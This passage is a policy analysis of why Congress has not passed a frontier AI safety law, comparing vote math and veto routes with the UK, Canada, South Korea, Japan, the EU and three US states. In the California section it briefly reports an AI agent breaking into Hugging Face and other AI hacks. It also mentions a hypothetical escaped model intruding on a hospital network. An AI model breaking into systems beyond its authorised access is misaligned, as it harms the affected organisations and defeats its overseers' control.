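Young said nobody had offered "a substantive objection" to the bill and that he would happily rename it. He and Cantwell reintroduced it in February 2026, this time to authorize CAISI, as Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* reported. The bill is voluntary and popular with companies, but it still hasn't received a floor vote.

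### Why the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed

The July 2024 markup also included the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz wrote with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. The committee approved it in a block with bills on sea turtles and illegally caught red snapper (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

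| | Future of AI Innovation Act | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for companies | None | Remove reported images within 48 hours |
| Committee approval | July 31, 2024, voice vote | July 31, 2024, voice vote |
| Senate vote in 2024 | None | Passed unanimously on December 3 |
| Must-pass bill in December 2024 | Left out of the defense bill | In the first spending bill, dropped from the second |
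| End of that Congress | Lapsed | Lapsed |
| Next Congress | Reintroduced in February 2026 | Signed on May 19, 2025 |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act also failed at first. Congressional leaders included it in the year-end spending deal they published on December 17, 2024, and Cruz's office announced that his bills were on track to become law that week (Senate Commerce Committee's *Multiple Cruz-Led, Bipartisan Bills Included in End-of-Congress Legislation*). Then Elon Musk and President-elect Trump urged Republicans to reject the whole deal. Axios (2024) reported on December 19 that the replacement left the act out. Neither man had objected to the act itself, and according to The Independent, Musk's company X had lobbied for it.

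In the new Congress, the Senate skipped the committee stage and passed the Take It Down Act by unanimous consent on February 13, 2025. The House committee then took up the Senate's text instead of writing its own. Its chairman, Brett Guthrie, said this would allow a House vote soon after the Easter break, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Committee Passes Take It Down Act* (2025). Democrat Kathy Castor proposed adding the Kids Online Safety Act, a change that would have sent the bill back to the Senate, but the committee rejected it by 31 votes to 20. On April 28 the House passed the bill by 409 to 2, under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

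*Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse* (Chow, 2025) describes how the bill gathered support. Two teenagers whose classmates had made fake nude images of them spent hours talking to congressional offices. Cruz's staff persuaded Meta and Snapchat to back the bill, partly by having the Federal Trade Commission enforce it and keeping the platforms' protection from lawsuits. Melania Trump also campaigned for it. A Cruz spokesperson said that the biggest challenge with such bills was "trying to secure priority and floor time" and that her support got this one through the House quickly.

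The Senate had already passed the bill unanimously while Cruz was in the minority, so his promotion to chairman explains less than it seems to. It mattered more that no senator objected. Twelve organizations warned that the bill could suppress lawful speech, but they could not place a hold. The delay was in the House, where the First Lady's campaign seems to have helped.

The two bills show that Congress will impose binding duties on technology companies and that a weaker bill isn't always easier to pass, but two cases are too few to tell which of the differences between them was decisive. A frontier safety bill could copy some of the act's features, such as a single text for both chambers and enforcement by an existing agency. Its supporters would have more trouble finding counterparts to the two teenagers, because the harm the bill is meant to prevent has mostly not happened.

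### Running out of days in 2026

As of July 21, 2026, the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year, Duball reported. A contested AI bill that needed seven of those days would have used about a fifth of them.

Cruz, now chairman, was considering a markup of AI bills on July 29. He had said it would cover only legislation with "a real chance of passing into law". The day before Duball's count, he and Marsha Blackburn met Trump to discuss her package of child-safety and copyright measures, but Trump did not give the package a final endorsement. Cruz then cancelled the markup, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, according to Stan. He said in September that the committee might still hold one.

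Waiting for the president's approval is a sensible way to avoid wasting floor time, but it also lets a president stop a bill before the committee votes, without a veto or an explanation.

In its few working days in September, the House also held no votes on AI safeguards, which Saxena reports 107 Democrats had asked for, or on the Science Committee's 11 AI bills. Judging by their committee votes, most of those bills could probably have passed under the same fast procedure as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, with limited debate, but the Speaker did not schedule them.

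Congress can act quickly when leaders want a bill, as it did with the permitting law that Trump signed on December 3. Senators introduced it in September, and the Senate voted 73 to 25 on November 9 to advance it, according to Crowell & Moring.

### Using a must-pass bill

Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill solves the problem of floor time, because leaders have already set aside time for the larger bill. To stop the measure, opponents then have to vote against soldiers' pay or government funding. But the negotiations usually happen in private, and the chairs of the committees responsible for the measure's subject can often keep it out of the final text. In 2024, Cruz and a few colleagues had only to withhold their agreement to block legislation.

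The chip-export controls in this year's defense bill have overcome that obstacle. Several had already been introduced as separate bills. A scandal at Nvidia in November gave members of both parties a reason to act, and Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers then circulated revised language. By December the controls had the support of both parties' House leaders and the chairman of the Senate committee that oversees export controls.

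To get a frontier AI safety bill into the defense bill, sponsors would need agreed text and the cooperation of the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee. No frontier safety bill is in that position. Chip controls also fit more naturally into a defense bill than audits of an AI company's safety plan, though tests for biological or cyber weapons would fit fairly well.

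### The votes in January 2027

The table applies the November results, counting allied independents as Democrats, and assumes that every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
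| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Sponsors could plausibly get the four Republican votes they need to end debate. Josh Hawley wrote a testing bill, John Kennedy planned a kill switch bill, Young wrote the 2024 bill with Cantwell, and Cruz has been negotiating over catastrophic risk. All four senators' terms run past January. But each has worked on a different text, and sponsors would need another Republican for every Democrat they lose. If five Democrats opposed a bill because it overrode state laws, sponsors would need nine Republicans to end debate and 16 to override a veto.

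Cruz will also return to his July 2024 position as the senior Republican on a committee that Cantwell is in line to chair. He could no longer cancel a markup, but he could still offer amendments, place a hold and keep a bill out of a must-pass package. His support would probably win over other Republicans, so sponsors have good reason to keep negotiating with him after he loses the chair.

To override a veto, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators, a quarter of the party's total, and 31 House Republicans, about 18%. Three House races were still uncalled at the start of December. If Democrats won all three, they would need 28 House Republicans.

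Ending debate on a bill takes 60 votes however many senators turn up, so a Democrat's absence makes it harder. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting, so it gets easier if opponents stay away. If six Republican senators missed an override vote, 63 votes would be enough, and Democrats would need seven Republicans instead of 11.

With 56 seats, Democrats could change Senate practice to let a simple majority end debate on bills. They would no longer need four Republican votes, but they would still need Trump's signature. They would also give up a protection they may want if they later lose the majority, mostly to pass bills he could veto.

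### What Trump might sign

Trump's statements about AI safety shifted during the autumn. On September 14 he said that he himself was a sufficient guardrail and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). Two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord with company executives and compared it to a constitution (CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026)).

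Around the 2026 elections, the president threatened to block Democrats' legislation generally. He told a podcast, "I'll become Mr. Veto", but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals", according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). CityNews' *Democrats win U.S. Senate, ending Republican dominance* (2026) reported that on election night he posted a picture of a red cap with "veto" on it.

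His later comments on AI were more mixed. Reuters quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. According to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders on November 19 that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

These statements suggest that Trump would very likely veto strict licensing but might sign a narrow bill. "Guardrails" could mean incident reports and tests for biological weapons, or just the voluntary accord. Trump has not said which duties he would accept in a statute, and he has not promised to veto the FRONTIER Act by name.

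The laws President Trump has signed are better evidence of what he would sign than his statements are. The TAKE IT DOWN Act put binding duties on platforms, so he doesn't reject every rule for technology companies. When he signed the permitting law, he praised its Democratic sponsors by name and said that "maybe the word bipartisan is the most important thing", the Associated Press reported. But both laws gave him something he wanted, since the first was his wife's cause and the second was meant to speed up energy projects and data centers.

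A frontier safety bill would probably need a similar attraction. Overriding state laws is the obvious candidate, but it would lose Democratic votes. Sponsors could instead present the bill as protection against Chinese theft of American models, or write parts of the president's accord into law. Using the accord would let him claim credit for the law, and companies that signed it would find the bill hard to oppose.

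### Ways around a veto

Congress rarely overrides a veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes* (2013) reports 233 regular vetoes from 1961 to early 2013, of which Congress overrode 37, or 15.9%. The chamber where the bill began votes first, and if the override fails there, the veto stands.

A bill can pass Congress unanimously and still not become law. In December 2025 Trump vetoed a Colorado water pipeline bill that both chambers had passed without opposition, and the House then failed to override him. Members who support a bill while the president is silent may not support it after he vetoes it, so sponsors of a safety bill can't assume that every Republican who votes for it would also vote to override a veto.

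An AI safety measure has better odds in a must-pass bill. A president has to sign or veto the whole bill, so Trump could not strike out an AI section and sign the rest. He vetoed the annual defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal online platforms' legal protections. Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. But he can stop a package before it passes, as he and Musk did in December 2024.

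Democrats and Republicans will also have to agree on the 12 annual spending bills, NPR notes. Those bills could give CAISI more money and staff, which would strengthen government testing without placing new duties on developers. Both chambers have rules that discourage members from writing new policy into spending bills, so an audit requirement would fit better in the defense bill.

Trump could also allow a bill to become law without his signature by letting the ten-day signing period run out while Congress is in session. This would suit a president who doesn't want to endorse a bill or take the blame for blocking it.

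If Congress adjourns before the ten days are up, an unsigned bill dies instead of becoming law. This is a pocket veto, and sponsors then have to pass a new bill through both chambers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes* (2015) explains. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so a bill such as the AI Kill Switch Act would have to reach Trump by about December 22 to give him the full ten days. If it arrived later, he could kill it by not signing, without a veto message or any chance of an override.

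### Signs that a bill is moving

The 2024 bill had cosponsors, company endorsements and hopeful quotes, but these are easy to get. The signs in the next table are harder to produce because they require someone to spend time or give something up.

| Sign | Why it is useful | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded committee vote with support from both parties | Shows who will defend the bill, unlike a voice vote | None for the FRONTIER Act |
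| A place on the calendar soon after the committee vote | The 2024 bill lost 20 weeks here | No frontier safety bill has one |
| The same text in both chambers | Avoids a late negotiation | The superintelligence ban has bills in both; the Senate talks on catastrophic risk have produced no public text |
| A likely objector who names specific changes | Sponsors can make the changes and ask for the hold to end | Cruz wants a role for judges and an answer on state laws |
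| Floor days, or a motion to end debate | Leaders have chosen the bill over other business | None scheduled |
| A formal White House statement on a numbered bill | Tells Republicans whether a veto is likely | None on the FRONTIER Act |
| A place in the final text of a must-pass bill | The responsible chairs have usually agreed | Chip controls only |

The timing of each sign matters too. The Commerce Committee approved the 2024 bill with five months left in that Congress, and an election took up much of that time. A markup by April 2027 would give sponsors about 20 months to find floor time, agree on one text and negotiate with Trump. If the first markup came in July 2028, they would have about five months and a presidential election to work around, as Cantwell and Young did in 2024.

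## Legislatures that acted and legislatures that stalled

The filibuster, rival committees and disputes over state law could each explain why Congress hasn't passed a frontier AI safety law. One way to test these explanations is to look at governments that lack at least one of these obstacles. The British government has a large majority and no filibuster, but it hasn't introduced a bill. Canada's bill died before the committee finished reviewing it. South Korea, Japan and three US states have passed laws, most of which impose light duties.

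### The United Kingdom

Britain's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November 2023, and developers voluntarily let it test new models. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 then said in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for Parliament, that it would seek a law to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026), a draft was supposed to be ready by the end of 2024. By March 2026, ministers had published neither a bill nor a consultation.

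Parliamentary procedure can't explain the UK's delay. Labour had won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, where the government largely controls the timetable. The House of Lords can usually delay a bill for about a year but can't block it permanently.

British ministers seem to have lost their enthusiasm. According to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian report from June 2025, they had planned a narrow bill requiring companies to submit large language models to the institute for testing, but postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration's policy and avoid discouraging investment. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, then planned a "comprehensive" bill that would also cover copyright.

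Adding copyright made the bill much harder to write. Testing rules affect a handful of developers, while copyright rules affect every musician, author and publisher whose work companies use to train models. Elton John and Paul McCartney were already campaigning against a proposal to let companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out.

In a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, 88% of Britons thought the government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk, so public opinion was not the problem in Britain.

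In 2026 the British government took small steps toward regulation. In August its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that Britain could regulate if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. On October 12 he announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* says the amendments would deal with loss-of-control risks and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses.

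Using a bill already moving through Parliament saves time, as attaching a measure to the defense authorization bill does in Washington. But in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the minister's plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She said incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services. If an escaped model broke into a hospital's network, the hospital might have to report it, but the model's developer would not.

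Britain's voluntary system depends on the US government. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models. Britain's testing institute has since resumed testing, including tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British statute could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain, but it couldn't stop the US government from objecting or a company from withdrawing its product.

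The only British bill aimed specifically at the most powerful AI systems comes from a Labour backbencher, Alex Sobel, who introduced a ban on superintelligence in September. The nonprofit ControlAI drafted it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition, which covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. Bills like this rarely pass without government support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that ministers have rejected a kill switch, that Parliament's human rights committee wants an AI bill, and that a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had not produced one.

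### Canada

In June 2022, Canada's government under Justin Trudeau introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. The government followed in September 2023 with a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI, as a stopgap until Parliament acted.

AIDA mainly covered "high-impact" uses of AI. After ChatGPT appeared, the government proposed amendments to cover general-purpose models too. A House of Commons committee was still reviewing C-27 when Trudeau, who was about to resign, prorogued Parliament in January 2025. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session and kills the government bills that haven't passed, as the end of a Congress does in the United States.

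AIDA failed partly through bad luck, since Trudeau's resignation had little to do with AI. But by then the bill had been before Parliament for two and a half years. Trudeau led a minority government and needed votes from other parties, and the committee had to settle arguments about privacy as well as AI. A separate AI bill might have moved faster, though it would still have needed opposition votes.

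The next government didn't try again. Evan Solomon, who became AI minister in 2025, suggested that Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Solomon says new federal AI strategy will track impact on jobs*). The strategy he published on June 4, 2026 proposed no single AI statute. According to Mondaq's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026), this suggests that AIDA will not return soon and that Ottawa will rely on privacy law, online safety rules and standards.

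CityNews' *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (2026) describes two bills that followed within days. Bill C-34 would impose a duty to act responsibly on chatbot companies, with measures against harmful content and procedures for users who mention suicide or violence. Bill C-36 would require organizations to be open about automated decisions that significantly affect people, with fines of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue for the worst offenses under the privacy law.

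Neither C-34 nor C-36 is a frontier safety statute. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called C-34 a good first step but said its effect would depend on the details (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). CityNews' *Ottawa’s new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026) reports that officials expect to need 18 months to set up the regulator that would enforce both bills. It also notes that C-36 is the government's third attempt to update the privacy law, so Canada's Parliament has struggled with privacy legislation as well as AI.

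### South Korea and Japan

South Korea hosted an international summit in May 2024 at which 16 AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments. That December, despite an acute political crisis, the National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it less than two weeks after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol.

The act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its main purpose is to help the Korean AI industry grow, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. It provides support for research, training, data infrastructure and startups alongside rules for three kinds of AI:

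- "high-impact" systems in areas such as energy, transportation and finance
- generative AI, whose output companies must label
- "high-performance" models, which the act identifies partly by the total computing used to train them and which carry safety duties

The rules for the last category are the closest to a frontier safety statute. But in January the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria, so the safety duties applied to nobody when they took effect.

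The act's penalties are light. Officials first order a company to correct a violation and can fine it only if it ignores the order, up to a maximum of 30 million won (about $20,300). The FRONTIER Act would allow about 50 times as much for each day of a violation. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year without investigations or fines, so no company could face a fine before late January 2027.

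South Korea's AI law requires foreign companies to appoint a local representative if they have global revenue of 1 trillion won, Korean revenue of 10 billion won or a million daily users in Korea. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) reported that the requirement covered OpenAI and Google. It gives officials someone to contact, which matters more in a country that imports many of its leading models than it would in the United States.

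Some Korean companies disliked South Korea's AI law. Lim Jung-wook, co-head of the Startup Alliance, asked "why do we have to be the first to do this?" in The News International's *South Korea passes world’s first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation*. Six months after the law took effect, companies still wanted clearer criteria for "high-impact" AI, according to the Korean newspaper Edaily. By then the National Assembly had amended the law, mostly to promote public purchases of AI and help people who have trouble using it.

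Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, said of South Korea's AI Act, "The legislation didn't pass because it's perfect," as quoted in CoinGeek's *South Korea's AI Act comes into force with safety measures* (2026). He said the country had needed a foundation for further discussion. Treating a first law as a foundation makes it easier to pass, but lawmakers have to strengthen it later.

Japan passed an even lighter law in May 2025, two years after it led the G7 countries in writing voluntary guidelines for AI developers, known as the Hiroshima Process. The act set up an AI headquarters under the prime minister and directs companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate harmful uses and give advice, but the act contains no fines. The governing coalition lacked a majority in the lower house at the time, and the absence of penalties probably made it easier to win the extra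 votes it needed.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law on August 1, 2024, is the strongest counterexample to the idea that only weak laws pass. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, and it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group. The EU is a poor comparison for Congress, however, because the act is a regulation that applies in 27 countries and needed the agreement of their governments as well as the European Parliament.

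The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since August 2, 2026. Key transparency requirements also took effect that day, according to IBTimes UK. In January, Cho (2026) wrote in *Could you be fined for AI content?* that most provisions would phase in through 2027. Some rules on high-risk uses may come later, since the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. Fear of losing investment can therefore weaken a law even after it has passed.

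### California's two attempts

California followed the same sequence as Washington but with a different outcome. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on AI in September 2023, and state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 the following February. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the earlier bill would have required developers to have safety protocols before training a model, a way to shut it down, risk assessments and outside audits. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen them.

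California's State Assembly passed SB 1047 by 41 votes to 9 in August 2024, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards even to a large system's most basic functions. He also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. The state's Chamber of Commerce thanked him and said the bill would have threatened California's place as the "global hub of innovation" (CalChamber, 2024).

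Newsom's later decisions cast doubt on his argument about size. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties on companies with large revenues. The new law still covered a small group of companies. Its duties differed much more from those in the vetoed bill, and followed a report from experts Newsom had appointed after the veto.

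SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but doesn't prescribe what the framework must achieve. They must also report on each new model and send risk summaries to the state for models they use internally. The law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report dangers.

Lawmakers cut a lot from the bill in its last months. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the source for the next table, attributes the changes to opponents' concerns.

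| Provision | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | From 2030 | None |
| Yearly revenue at which the heaviest duties start | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, after yearly advice from a state department |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
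| Certain serious incidents | Reportable without actual harm | Reportable only if they cause harm |

OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, less than a year after lawmakers had cut a plain duty to report such incidents from SB 53. The law requires a company to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the break-in physically hurt no one. OpenAI might still have had to report it under another clause, on models that deceive their developer, but that clause requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk.

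Even after the cuts, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53, and the state Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a group of technology executives, wanted more changes. Anthropic, labor unions and AI safety groups supported it. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none in May 2025, before the Assembly added most of the frontier duties. It passed the final version by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The cuts seem to have done more to get the governor's signature than to win votes.

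Newsom has since returned to several ideas he vetoed. On September 9, 2026, he signed two laws setting rules for AI auditors, although Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) notes that neither requires a developer to hire one. Nine days later, he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require a kill switch, outside checks of companies' frameworks, and wider incident reporting. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links his change of position to the summer's AI hacks and the public alarm that followed.

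The recommendations came out on November 18. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state, not companies, would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom has raised the possibility of a special legislative session, but he leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether to pursue the proposals.

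### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewritten act dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

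Illinois then used the same template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that the three laws have almost identical definitions of catastrophic risk and the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The table compares them with the bill Newsom vetoed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
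|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | In stages, January 2027 and January 2028 |
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audits | Yes | No | No | Every year |
| Shutdown mechanism | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | Tied to training cost | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

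Sources disagree about whether New York requires an audit. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, writes that New York requires a single audit when a company first becomes large enough. Davis Wright Tremaine and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) both say New York has no such requirement. The table follows the two law firms, which compared the states' laws in more detail.

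Illinois senators announced SB 315 on May 13, 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, less than eight weeks later. Much of the negotiating had happened before the announcement. Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, describes two long hearings in April on nearly four dozen AI bills, followed by private talks that included OpenAI and Anthropic. The sponsor, Democrat Mary Edly-Allen, had started with a stricter bill that also required companies to protect children from chatbots. She switched to SB 315 after what she called "recommendations and red lines" emerged from the talks.

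Illinois lawmakers made their audit requirement easier to accept without removing it, which California had not managed to do. TechNet complained that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, replied that specialist firms and the big accounting companies could do the work. According to Capitol News Illinois, lawmakers then clarified who could act as an auditor and how companies could protect their secrets, and moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

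OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. OpenAI had raised concerns about SB 53 the year before, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). By May 2026 its policy chief, Ann O'Leary, was praising all three states for helping to create a nationwide approach in the absence of a federal law. Industry lobbyists had urged Illinois to help set a "de facto" national standard, according to Schweikert's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (2026). A third law similar to the first two cost these companies less than a different set of rules would have.

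The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. These votes are the best evidence from any state that Republicans will vote for binding duties on frontier developers. But the law requires less of companies than its audit requirement suggests, because auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework, as Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill, pointed out.

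California and Illinois also stopped their cities from regulating frontier models. This was fairly easy because few cities had such rules, whereas Congress would override existing state laws if it did the same to states.

### Which obstacles were present?

The ratings below are rough judgments. "Divided committees" means rival committees held up the bill, and "federal-state conflict" includes federal attempts to displace state laws.

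| Case | Veto points | Divided committees | Industry opposition | Fear of losing investment | Federal-state conflict | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Many | Yes | Mixed | Yes, mostly to China | Yes | No frontier safety law |
| United Kingdom | Few | No | Unclear | Yes | No | No government bill |
| Canada | Some | No | Some | Yes, after 2025 | Minor | Bill lapsed |
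| South Korea | Some | No | Some | Yes | No | Law with tiny fines |
| Japan | Some | No | Little | Yes | No | Law without fines |
| California, 2024 | Governor | No | Strong | Yes | Minor | Vetoed |
| California, 2025 | Governor | No | Mixed | Some | Yes | Law after cuts |
| New York | Governor | No | Mixed | Some | Yes | Law after cuts |
| Illinois | Governor | No | Mixed | Little | Yes | Law with audits |

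Britain is the clearest evidence that the filibuster is not the only obstacle to AI safety laws. Its government could have passed a testing law with its own members' votes, but ministers preferred not to. A reluctant leader can stop a bill almost as effectively as the U.S. Senate's 60-vote rule, as California Governor Gavin Newsom did in 2024 when he vetoed the state's AI safety bill, SB 1047.

Even so, the number of veto points may matter a lot once leaders want a law. Pritzker wanted one and got it within weeks, but an American president who wanted one would still need 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans now hold 53 seats, so they would need at least seven votes from the other party. Democrats held about three-quarters of the seats in California's Senate, so SB 53, which passed with 29 of 40 votes, could clear a 60% threshold without Republican support. Illinois is more encouraging for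 sponsors in Congress because all House Republicans there supported the bill.

Divided committees seem to be a mostly American problem. House members in Washington split one draft into 11. In South Korea, 19 bills were combined into one. The problem may be solvable, since California's SB 53 passed three Senate committees with no votes against it, although the bill was much narrower then.

Fear of losing investment was present almost everywhere, including in places that passed laws, so it predicts a weak law better than no law. It stopped the bill in Britain, helped produce small fines and a long grace period in South Korea, and was one of the main arguments against SB 1047 in California. States may find this fear easier to overcome than national governments do. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, which is too much for a developer to give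 up to avoid a safety plan and an audit.

Combining AI safety with other disputed issues also appears to be an obstacle, though the table omits it. Britain added copyright to its planned AI bill, and Canada combined AI with privacy. Both governments faced more opponents as a result, and neither bill passed. South Korea also wrote a broad act, but it included subsidies and support for companies, which gave legislators reasons to vote for it. Sponsors in Congress may therefore lose less support by attaching research money to a safety bill than by attaching another disputed issue.

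These cases can't show which obstacle matters most. Five obstacles, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the table has only nine rows. New York also copied much of its final text from California, and Illinois copied from both, so these three successes are closer to one case than to three. Laws that differ greatly in whom they affect also count as the same result. South Korea's safety duties applied to no known model when they began, while the Illinois audits will apply to several of the largest companies in the world.

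The governments also face different choices. Illinois doesn't have to worry about losing a military advantage to China, and AI companies that want a single federal standard can accept a state law as a temporary substitute. Britain depends on American developers for the models it tests. A national law in the United States would affect the companies' home base, their chip supply and their relations with the Pentagon, so they might fight it harder than they fought SB 315.

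California could provide a cleaner test of whether the number of veto points matters in 2027, because its legislature would consider powers like those in SB 1047 under the same rules as in 2024. If the next governor signs a bill with a shutdown power and mandatory audits, the number of veto points can't explain the change. The incidents of summer 2026, the companies' new positions or the governor's own views would be more likely explanations.
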